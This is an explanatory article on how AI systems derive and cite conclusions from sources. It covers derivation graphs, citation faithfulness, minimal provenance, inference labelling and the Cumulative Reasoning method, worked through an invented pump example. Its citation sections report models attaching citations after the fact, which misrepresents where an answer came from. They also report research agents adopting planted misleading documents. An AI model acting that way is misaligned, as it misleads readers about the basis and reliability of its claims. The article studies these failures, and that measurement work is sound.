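# Cumulative reasoning in AI systems: building on sources with inferences that can be traced

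## Sources, claims and inferences

Cumulative reasoning in AI systems means drawing conclusions from sources and then using those conclusions as premises for further ones. A system that reasons this way can reach conclusions that appear in none of the documents it has read. Most such systems use a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce text. Many run as agents, meaning that the model searches, opens documents and uses other software over many steps before it answers.

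Drawing conclusions from sources is attractive because many useful questions are not answered in any single document. But these conclusions are harder to check than repeated statements, which a reader can compare with the source. No source states the conclusion, so the reader has to know which claims it is based on and whether it follows from them.

### From repeating a source to extending it

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies how a generated sentence can relate to its source sentences. A quotation copies all or part of a source sentence, a compression paraphrases or summarises, and an inference follows logically from source sentences without restating them. A leftover category covers cases such as negation. A sentence can relate differently to different sources, for example by quoting one and compressing two others.

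The boundaries between these relations are blurry. When several annotators labelled the same examples, their agreement on the type of relation was between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That seems about right for the material, because "The pump is old" could be a loose paraphrase of an installation date or a conclusion drawn from it, and a summary can become an inference without anyone noticing. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, used the same three relations and found that models handle quotation well and inference poorly.

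A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, without using a source. Such an answer may well be correct, but it relies on nothing outside the model that a reader could check or correct. It is still an answer from memory even if a document happens to contain the same claim, which causes problems when citations are added.

### A pump, three sources and two conclusions

The following example is invented. A system has three sources about a pump in an industrial plant:

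- **Source A**, a plant record: the operator installed this T-40 pump in 2015.
- **Source B**, the maker's bulletin: T-40 pumps built before 2017 left the factory without a shut-off valve.
- **Source C**, a safety rule: operators must inspect pumps without the valve every year.

The system draws two conclusions:

- **D1** (from A and B): this pump has no shut-off valve.
- **D2** (from D1 and C): the operator must inspect this pump every year.

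Nobody wrote D2 down anywhere. The plant record has no mention of valves, and the safety rule has no mention of this pump.

A *source* is a document, dataset, measurement or tool result from outside the model, from which the system takes claims. A *base claim* is a statement that the system takes directly from a source. The bulletin, including its tables, date and any later corrections, is a source, and its statement about pumps built before 2017 is a base claim. A, B and C refer to both the sources and the base claims taken from them. A *derived claim*, such as D1 or D2, is a statement that the system infers from base claims or earlier derived claims. A *premise* is any claim that an inference step uses. The reasoning is cumulative because D1 is the conclusion of one step and a premise in the next.

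A source or a set of premises *supports* a claim if it gives good reason to believe the claim. The strongest form of support is *entailment*, which means that if the premises are true, the claim must be true. In logic, premises either entail a claim or they don't. Inferences in ordinary language are rarely that clear-cut, so programs that check them usually estimate entailment as a score. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as *E*(*P*, *H*), the probability, from 0 to 1, that premises *P* entail a statement *H*. In the paper's example, the premises are that Sarah has put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk, and that the sun is setting. The statement that she is going for an evening run might then score 0.85. A statement with a low score may still be true. For example, these premises don't entail that Sarah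 lives in Philadelphia, but she may live there.

On their strictest standard, every derived claim must score exactly 1 given all the claims before it. For the pump this requires

*E*((A, B, C), D1) = 1 and *E*((A, B, C, D1), D2) = 1.

D2 passes. D1 does not, for a reason that takes a little finding.

A *derivation graph* records the claims, with arrows running from premises to conclusions and no loops. Here the arrows run from A and B to D1, and from D1 and C to D2. The ban on loops prevents circular reasoning, which is easy to introduce by accident. Suppose the system enters D2 in the maintenance schedule, and a later step finds the pump on the yearly list and takes this as evidence that it has no valve. D1 now rests on D2, which rests on D1, so the two claims look well supported when they only support each other. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues,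 2023) presents a method built around such a graph, in which the system adds only steps that pass a check.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

D1 falls short of a full score because of the kind of inference behind it. Philosophers usually distinguish deduction, induction and abduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) puts the main division between deduction and the other two.

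In *deduction*, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Zhang and colleagues give an example about something named Rock. The premises are that Rock is an animal but not a mammal, all monkeys are mammals, every animal is either a monkey or a bird, all birds can fly, and anything that can fly has wings. Since Rock is not a mammal, it is not a monkey, so it must be a bird, which means it can fly and therefore has wings. Every step is valid, but the premise that every animal is a monkey or a bird is obviously false, so the argument does not establish that Rock has wings.

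*Induction* is inference from observed frequencies to a particular case or a generalisation. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she very probably speaks both, though she could be among the other 4%.

*Abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone then sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up, but they may be former business partners with money matters to settle. The conclusion is also only the best of the explanations that somebody thought of, a weakness the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described as settling for "the best of a bad lot".

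Induction and abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion even when the reasoner makes no mistakes. But if a valid deduction leads to a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false.

OpenStax's textbook chapter *5.4 Types of Inferences* explains how to test whether a deduction is valid by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Besides being circular, the maintenance-schedule loop fails this test because a plant may inspect a pump yearly for other reasons. Logicians call this second error affirming the consequent.

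D1 also fails. If a mechanic fitted a shut-off valve in 2019, A and B would both still be true (the operator installed the pump in 2015, and the maker built it without a valve), but the pump would have one. D1 is a good guess presented as a deduction, because it needs a premise that appears in neither source, namely that nobody fitted a valve later. With that premise written out, D1 follows deductively, given also that a pump must be built before it can be installed, which most readers would accept without seeing it stated.

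*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) describes the same problem in an example about films. Given running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three parts of *The Lord of the Rings*, a system reports 558 minutes for the trilogy. The addition is correct, but the evidence specifies the theatrical edition for the first figure and no edition for the other two. The total therefore depends on the assumption that all three figures refer to the same kind of release. It also depends on knowing which films make up the trilogy.

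The system could infer the missing premise about the valve by induction, from finding that plants hardly ever modify old T-40 pumps. It could also use abduction: it could search the maintenance log, find no entry for a valve, and decide that the best explanation is that nobody fitted one. Both inferences are reasonable, but new information, such as an invoice for a valve kit, could overturn either. In that case, the step from the completed premises to D1 would still be valid, but one of the premises would be false. D1 and D2 would both lose their support, even though the system had applied the safety rule correctly.

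It is therefore important to write the premise out so that someone can check it, in this case by going to look at the pump. D1 is probably also closer than the example of Rock's wings to a typical inference in a written report, because people and language models both leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

### What a citation leaves open

Suppose the system answers that the operator must inspect this pump every year, and links to the safety rule. That one link can appear to settle three separate questions: whether the source is right, whether the claim follows from it, and whether the system actually used it.

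A source can be wrong even when every inference drawn from it is valid. If a clerk entered 2015 for a pump that arrived in 2018, the whole chain fails, and checking the reasoning will not reveal the error. Some well-known methods deliberately do not assess whether sources are correct. Rashkin et al. ask whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passage and *s* is the system's statement, and they leave the quality of *P* to other measures. You et al. likewise assume that something else has verified the base claims.

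Much depends on that assumption. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote misleading documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the material available to deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Adding one such document raised the average share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion, rather than merely mentioning it, from 0% to 54.7%. By default the documents imitated papers from high-authority institutions, so the figure measures the effect of a good forgery, and the average bad web page might do less harm. However, the researchers had kept only documents that five search-equipped models all recognised as misleading when asked to verify them. Three of those models also powered the open-source agents in the test, so models that could spot the falsehood in a focused check still adopted it during a research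 task.

A working link does not show that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in reports from 14 models. Among the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to it, depending on the model. The paper calls this measure "factual accuracy", which could mislead readers because the test only compares a claim with the cited page, so a faithful report of a false page passes.

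Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring method. A language model did the judging, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. The method also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the system may not have meant it to cover. And it compared each claim with one cited page at a time. D2 would score poorly under that rule, because the safety rule does not mention this pump, the plant record does not mention inspections, and the claim follows only from all three sources together with the premise about the valve. A low score can therefore mean either that the system made something up or that it made a sound inference but gave one link where the reader needed several.

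The least familiar question is whether the system used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then attach whichever retrieved document agrees. The citation is correct, but it misrepresents where the answer came from, and a reader who checks the document won't notice. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and reports it in up to 57% of citations.

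In the test behind such figures, the experimenter copies a few words of the model's answer into a passage the model did not cite, asks the question again, and checks whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and added a control condition in which no words were copied. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

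Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for about 3% on a set from the wider web. Agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. These lower figures are not directly comparable with the 57%, because Khan and Bhuyan used small models and counted every case, whereas the original test counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer. The test is also limited because the doctored passage contains a fragment of the answer. A moved citation shows that surface wording can determine where the link goes, but not what produced the answer.

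Even when a claim is true and its source supports it, it matters whether the system used that source to produce the claim. Perhaps it matters little for a single answer that nobody builds on, but it matters when something changes. Suppose the maker corrects the bulletin, and the system looks for every claim that depended on it. If D1 came from trained memory and the link to B was added afterwards, removing B will not remove whatever produced D1, and the model may write it again. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it, and gives each its own type of link in the record of an agent's work. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

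### Long tasks and reused conclusions

This was a smaller worry when a system read five passages and wrote two sentences. Agents now work for hours on one task, and in one experiment Onweller and colleagues allowed up to 150 searches and other tool calls. An agent keeps a running record of its plans, evidence and intermediate analyses, and in later steps it reads that record instead of returning to the documents. Zhu and colleagues, in their study of misleading documents, describe how an agent can compress doubtful material into this record early on and reuse it in the final report without verifying it.

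When a system divides work among several agents, citations are easily lost as one agent hands its work to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in finished reports back to the agent responsible, and one distinct type of error it lists is reliance on input that an earlier step passed on without a citation. In the pump example, one agent might pass on only the line "T-40: yearly inspection". The agent that receives it can plan a budget around that line or store it in a memory that outlasts the task, but cannot tell from it that the conclusion was an inference, or that it holds only if nobody ever fitted a valve.

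## Taking claims from sources

An agent can drop a conclusion's conditions when passing it to another agent, as happened with "T-40: yearly inspection". The system can also drop conditions earlier, when it takes a base claim from its source, so the conclusion never has them. That loss is harder to catch because every later step may be valid.

To take a claim from a source, a system usually retrieves a passage and splits either the passage or its own answer into single claims. It then links each claim to the text that appears to support it and checks whether the text does support it.

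*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common retrieval setup, applied to medical questions. A program cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then gives the language model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Cutting can separate a statement from context it depends on. If "Pumps built before 2017" is a heading in the maker's bulletin and the cut falls just below it, the model may receive a line about missing valves without the date.

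Splitting sentences into claims matters because one sentence often contains several, and a source may support only some of them. In "The operator installed this T-40 in 2015 without a shut-off valve", the plant record supports the installation date but not the statement about the valve. A judge who has to give the whole sentence one verdict will be wrong about one of the two claims. Once the system has split the sentence, each claim can have its own link. Each link is then usually tested with an entailment score, with the linked passage as the premise.

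### The smallest passage that gives the same answer

A link to a 35-page document is little help to someone checking one name in it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes this problem in a project with journalists who wanted to extract officers' names from over 1.5 million pages of police records on the use of force. Asking a model which sentences it relied on works badly. Across three models, the sentences named were enough to reproduce the original answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

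Lin and colleagues therefore define provenance by a test. Let *T* be the text, as a sequence of sentences, and let *A* = *L*(*T*, *Q*) be the answer that model *L* gives to question *Q* about it. A selection *P* of those sentences, kept in their original order, is *verifiable provenance* if the same model gives an equivalent answer from *P* alone. It is *minimal provenance* if, in addition, removing any single sentence *s* changes the answer:

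*L*(*P*, *Q*) ≈ *A*, and *L*(*P* without *s*, *Q*) ≉ *A* for every *s* in *P*.

The sign ≈ means that two answers are identical or that a language model judges them to mean the same thing, as with "2012" and "year 2012". In a check on 2,000 sentence pairs, models judged this correctly about 94% of the time.

A selection of sentences is minimal if removing any one of them changes the model's answer, but a smaller selection from it may still give the same answer. Suppose the model gives the same answer from a four-sentence text, from its first three sentences, and from its first sentence alone, but from no other selection. The first three sentences are then minimal, although the first would have been enough. Lin and colleagues call a selection *strictly minimal* if no smaller selection from it works. In more than 95% of the tasks they tested, a path of one-sentence deletions led from the full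 text to the minimal passage, and for such tasks the two definitions coincide.

Finding a minimal passage by brute force takes a lot of computation, because a text of *n* sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections. Even deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours on a set of scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original questions.

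The program BLIP works in two phases. It first divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model reproduces its answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranking. In the second phase, it deletes sentences from the selected blocks, starting at the end, in batches of one, two, four and so on. Whenever a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores the batch and goes back to single sentences. It repeats the pass until it can delete nothing more. Working backwards leaves the start of the prompt unchanged, which saves money because providers charge less for text that a model has just processed.

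The resulting passages made up about 3% to 12% of the document on average. Finding a passage took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the question, which roughly doubled the total cost. Every passage reproduced the answer because BLIP keeps only passages that do. A more informative test used questions about two sets of tables for which the correct rows were known. BLIP found exactly those rows 96% to 100% of the time, while models asked to name the rows did so 58% to 83% of the time.

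A passage that reproduces the model's answer does not necessarily support it. If the model answers incorrectly from the full text, its minimal provenance will reproduce the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks when a scientific article appeared, and one of the passages that yield the right year is an entry in the reference list for a different article. Similarly, if the question asks for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the correct answer and counts as minimal provenance. When the model can answer correctly without the source, as in the Berlin example, it will probably give the same answer whichever sentence it gets, so the minimal passage could be irrelevant.

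Minimality can even remove a qualifier. Suppose the bulletin has the heading "Pumps built before 2017" and, on the line below, "T-40: no shut-off valve". Someone asks whether the T-40 has a shut-off valve, and the model answers no. BLIP deletes the heading because the model can give that answer without it, and the reader gets a short passage that matches the answer. If the model had answered "not if it was built before 2017", BLIP would have kept the heading. Minimal provenance therefore works best on claims that already include their conditions.

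### Labelling how a sentence uses its source

BLIP reconstructs the link to the sources after the model has answered, whereas with GenProve, Wei and colleagues train a model to write the link as part of the answer. After each sentence, the model adds a tag that lists the document and position of every supporting sentence and labels the relation as *quotation*, *compression* or *inference*. A reader who sees "inference" at least knows not to look for the same words in the source.

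The training data started as an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the tags, annotators removed unusable examples, and three experts then checked whether the cited sentences supported each answer sentence and whether the relation was right. Their fairly generous standard for inference allowed commonsense conclusions that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it, so D1 would probably have passed even if no one had written out the premise about later valve fittings.

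Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, learned to imitate the checked answers. In the second, it wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score combined similarity to the reference answer with the accuracy of the tags. For accuracy they used F1, which balances precision *p* (the share of the model's links that are correct) against recall *r* (the share of the reference links that the model found):

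F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

A link counts as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all match the reference. If the reference has one quotation and one inference, and the model finds both sentences but labels the inference a compression, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

GenProve reached an average F1 of 51 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 33 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 45 for GLM-4.5, the best of the 14 other models. Nearly all the improvement came from imitation, which alone raised F1 to 50. The second stage did more for the overall rating a language model gave the answers. When Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for similarity to the reference, F1 rose to 60 but the text of the answers got much worse, so a system can apparently get better at citing while getting worse at answering. GenProve scored 92 when it only had to find the right document, which was far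 easier than finding the right sentence and relation.

The difference between relations was large. A language model rated the links of each type from 0 to 5:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B (untrained) | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

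The safer reading of these scores is that models are poor at recognising and declaring their own inferences, not that GPT-5 or Gemini can hardly draw any. The judge penalised answers that lacked a relation type found in the reference, and the parallel instructions for human raters set the score for a missing type at 0. A model that found the right evidence but labelled the link a compression could therefore score very badly on inference. People also disagree about these labels, as the agreement figures for TROVE showed, and GenProve had the advantage of training on examples labelled the same way as the test. Mislabelling is still a problem for cumulative reasoning, because an inference labelled as a compression looks like a base claim.

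### How often the cited source supports the claim

Researchers have been measuring support for several years, in smaller and smaller units. Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test, AIS ("attributable to identified sources"), applies to a whole statement. FActScore (2023) splits generated biographies into short single facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. ALCE, a set of tests from the same year, measures the recall and precision of citations, though Wei and colleagues object that it works with whole passages or documents and does not locate the evidence inside them.

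Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that earlier models often made up references when researchers asked them about orthopaedic guidelines. Readers can easily expose a made-up reference because they can't find it, but they need longer to rule out a real page that doesn't support the claim.

SourceCheckup tests for this second failure in medical answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the program generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each response into statements, and checks each statement against the sources the response provides. The language model that does the checking agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

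*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied SourceCheckup to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

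Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses, though the responses may instead have been very short. If every response had five statements and each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of responses would be fully supported. The actual share was slightly more than half. Clustering would help a reader who can tell which responses are bad, but an average support rate doesn't identify them.

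Wu and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, so their rates are a poor guide to the newest systems. The rates that Onweller and colleagues found in research reports in 2026 come from a different task and a stricter rule about citations, so the difference between the two sets of rates does not measure progress. The 2026 rates do suggest that the problem persisted in later models.

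A supported claim may also rest on an unsuitable source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes this point about health information, where a reader needs to know a study's design, date and population, and who is behind it. In the pump example, the system could quote the bulletin accurately but from the wrong edition.

### How a base claim drifts

When a system restates a claim from a source, the change in meaning can be very small. The system leaves out a dose or a date, or changes "was associated with" to "lowers", and the new sentence still looks like a summary of the original.

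Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary could widen a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group so that the claim covers a whole category, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

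According to one abstract, dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, which leaves out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and adds a claim of safety. Another result compared blood clots within 90 days in patients who had hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis. The summary applied it to hip and knee replacements in general, with no time limit.

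A third abstract reported that, among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also presents a correlation as a cause. Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that affect their risk. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count causal overstatement separately, so they give no rate for this error, which may be the more serious one.

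Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion. When simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o included such a conclusion in 65 of its summaries and LLaMA 3.3 in 89, while the three Claude models ranged from 19 to 40. The paper describes LLaMA's summaries as 39 times more likely to contain such conclusions, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of texts containing them rose about four and a half times.

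Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Experts writing for other experts set a high standard, though, and a university press office might have done worse.

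Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire much as telling people not to think of something does, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

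The study's latest tests took place in March 2025, and models of the same period differed greatly, which is a reason not to assume any particular rate for later ones. The scoring was also strict. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had drawn the broader conclusion, not whether the evidence justified it. They counted changing "was frequent" to "is common" as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would accept that change.

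The pump example shows why AI systems perhaps shouldn't reword the claims they take from sources. According to Source B, T-40 pumps built before 2017 left the factory without a shut-off valve. Suppose the system stores this as B*, "T-40 pumps have no shut-off valve". B* omits the date and changes "left the factory without" to "have no".

For the pump from 2015, the system still derives D1 and D2, and both may be true. But if the plant also has a T-40 that the maker built in 2019 with a valve, the system will wrongly conclude that this pump has no valve and, by applying the safety rule correctly, that it needs yearly inspection. Every other T-40 will go onto the list in the same way, and any budget or staffing plan based on the list will be wrong too.

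B* also removes the installation date from D1's premises. The system now only needs to know that the pump is a T-40, whereas the original claim also required the date to show that the pump is old enough. If the clerk's date of 2015 later turns out to be wrong and the pump was installed in 2018, nothing in the derivation graph will prompt the system to reconsider D1.

Then there is the tense. B leaves open whether a mechanic fitted a valve after the pump left the factory, which is why D1 fell short of full support. B*, read as a statement about all T-40 pumps, rules that out, so

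*E*((A, B*), D1) = 1.

The drift has turned an incomplete inference into a valid deduction from a premise that nobody established. A verifier that compares D1 only with its premises would score the drifted version higher than the accurate one. To find the error, it would have to compare B* with the bulletin.

### What splitting leaves behind

Splitting an answer into single claims makes that comparison easier, but it can change what a claim means. Suppose an answer reads: "T-40 pumps built before 2017 have no shut-off valve unless someone has fitted one. They need yearly inspection." The second sentence is about old pumps that still lack a valve. Once it is separated from the first, "they" has nothing to refer to, and a program that replaces it with "T-40 pumps" turns a correct statement into a false claim about all T-40 pumps.

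How much context a claim needs depends partly on whether a person or a model will read it. Lin and colleagues asked eight people to judge the evidence for answers about four documents. The participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for ordinary retrieved text. But one minimal passage from a police report identified the "involved officer" as the reporting officer, John Smith (an invented name), and left readers unsure whether he had used force or only written the report. In a financial document, BLIP kept a mention of Amazon that the model needed to interpret "we employed 29,239 people", although the participants could work out the company for themselves.

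The obvious remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. The pump claim becomes "T-40 pumps built before 2017 need yearly inspection if nobody has fitted a shut-off valve", which is clumsy but safe to store. Rewriting a claim can also change its meaning, so the system should compare the new version with both the original passage and the fragment it replaced.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the relation between them. For example, "The pump failed because it had no valve" splits into "the pump failed" and "the pump had no valve". A source may support both, and the answer would then score 100% even though nobody had checked whether the missing valve caused the failure. A splitter has to keep the causal claim as a third item, with its own link and its own test.

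## Proposing and admitting an inference

Once a system has accurate base claims, it can combine them. Before D1 can serve as a premise for D2, something must propose D1, and something must decide whether to add it to the store of claims that later steps use. That decision is called *admission*, and it usually depends on a *verifier*, the model, program or person that judges whether the proposed claim follows from its premises. A language model that writes "so this pump has no valve" and carries on has proposed and admitted the claim in one step. The main idea of Cumulative Reasoning is to separate the two.

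### How Cumulative Reasoning works

Zhang and colleagues divide the work among a proposer, a verifier and a reporter. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The store starts with the base claims.
2. The proposer reads claims from the store, together with the question, and writes one new claim.
3. The verifier reads the new claim and its premises, and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the verifier accepts the claim, it joins the derivation graph, and later steps can use it. Otherwise the system discards it.
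5. The reporter decides whether the store now holds enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, the system returns to step 2, up to a fixed limit.

In most of the experiments, one language model filled all three roles, with different instructions and examples for each. The reporter had less freedom than the description suggests, because on the logic problems the researchers set the number of intermediate claims in advance, usually at two.

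The proposer receives the question the system is trying to answer, but on the logic problems the verifier does not. This seems wise, because a verifier given the desired conclusion might too readily accept a step that leads to it. The instructions also tell the proposer not to use common knowledge from outside the premises.

In the pump example, the proposer might read A and B and suggest D1. A strict verifier would reject D1 because neither source rules out a valve fitted later. The proposer could then suggest the weaker claim that this pump left the factory without a valve, which the verifier would accept. The safety rule applies to pumps that have no valve now, so the reporter cannot answer until someone checks whether this pump has one. A lenient verifier would admit both D1 and D2 to the store, and the reporter would give the operator a confident yes.

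The usual alternative is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes its reasoning as a single sequence of steps and then answers. A wrong step stays in the text and can cause errors in later steps. A common improvement, self-consistency, runs many chains and takes the most frequent answer. In *tree of thought*, the model considers several possible next steps, judges them, and continues from the promising ones, but a result on one branch is normally not available on another. If the model works out on one branch that the pump left the factory without a valve, and on another what the safety rule requires, it cannot reach D2 on either. Cumulative Reasoning puts every accepted claim in one store, so a later step can combine any of them.

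One of the paper's examples asks whether GPT-3 is popular. According to the premises, every giant language model performs well, researchers use every model that performs well, and any model that researchers use is popular. BERT is a giant language model, and if BERT is one, so is GPT-3. Using chain of thought, GPT-4 worked out that GPT-3 is a giant language model, then claimed that the premises gave no information about its performance and answered "unknown". Using Cumulative Reasoning, it first wrote down that GPT-3 is a giant language model with good performance, then that researchers use it, and correctly concluded that GPT-3 is popular.

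### Results on the models of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. FOLIO is a collection of logic problems in ordinary language, each with the answer true, false or unknown. On 534 of these problems based on Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with Cumulative Reasoning, 85.0% with a vote over 16 chains of thought, and 80.5% when it answered directly. After the researchers removed 74 problems they considered faulty, Cumulative Reasoning scored 98.0% and the vote 96.1%, a difference of nine problems out of 460.

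In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in (10 − 6) × 5 + 4. Cumulative Reasoning solved 98 of 100 puzzles and visited about 15 intermediate states per puzzle, while tree of thought solved 74 and visited about 62. On four sets of logic problems, its advantage over tree of thought was between zero and just over two percentage points. One possible reason for the smaller advantage is that an inference in prose is much harder for a verifier to check than a step like 10 − 6 = 4.

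The third test was MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. At level 5, the hardest, accuracy rose from 22.4% with a strong form of chain of thought to 32.1%, which the paper reports as a 43% relative gain. The gain was much smaller, from 23.9% to 27.3%, when both methods also received the model's earlier answers as hints.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Such a model can propose a step, detect a mistake and go back within the same text. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a 500-problem test, the top score in January 2026 was 96.4%, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because their scores are too similar to distinguish them. Cumulative Reasoning with GPT-4, without running code, got at most 58% on 500 MATH problems. Getting the right answer to problems like these no longer requires three separate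 roles.

A model that reaches the right answer may still take invalid steps on the way. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave models 900 logic problems, each with several valid proofs, and asked for as many proofs as possible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp found at least one valid proof for 61% of the problems with its reasoning mode off and 88% with it on. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 96%, but about 10% of the proofs it offered were still invalid. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. An extra invalid proof does little harm if the system only needs an answer, but a system that stores the intermediate claims and builds on them must be able to identify which proofs were invalid.

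### A theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues also prove that Cumulative Reasoning is at least as likely to reach the right conclusion as the alternatives:

*P*(self-consistency) ≤ *P*(tree of thought) ≤ *P*(Cumulative Reasoning).

The proof considers a problem with two steps and only one correct path. Let *p*₁ be the chance of getting the first step right in one try, and *p*₂ the chance of then getting the second right. One complete chain succeeds with probability *p*₁*p*₂, so the chance that at least one of *n* independent chains succeeds is

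1 − (1 − *p*₁*p*₂)ⁿ.

With a verifier, the system can make up to *n* tries at the first step, keep the right result, and then make up to *n* tries at the second. Its chance of success is

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ],

which is never smaller. If both steps have a 50% chance and *n* is 2, complete chains succeed 44% of the time and separate steps 56%. Complete chains do worse because both right steps have to turn up in the same chain, whereas a verifier can save a right first step from a chain that would have failed later.

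This part of the theorem depends on a near-perfect verifier. If the verifier sometimes keeps the wrong first step or throws away the right one, the second formula no longer gives the chance of success.

The comparison between tree of thought and Cumulative Reasoning also assumes that adding verified claims to the proposer's context never lowers its chance of producing the next correct step. With that assumption, Cumulative Reasoning is at least as good at each step and therefore overall. But this is close to assuming the conclusion, because the main difference between the methods is that Cumulative Reasoning gives the proposer more verified claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't always behave this way, and that a growing store of claims makes the context more complicated.

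### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Real verifiers make mistakes of two kinds, rejecting good claims and accepting bad ones. Suppose a proposed claim is right with probability *q*, and the verifier accepts right claims at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Out of all proposals, a share *qa* is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *q*)*b* is wrong and accepted. The share of admitted claims that are right is therefore

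*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

With *a* = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Wrong claims accepted (*b*) | Right share if *q* = 0.8 | Right share if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

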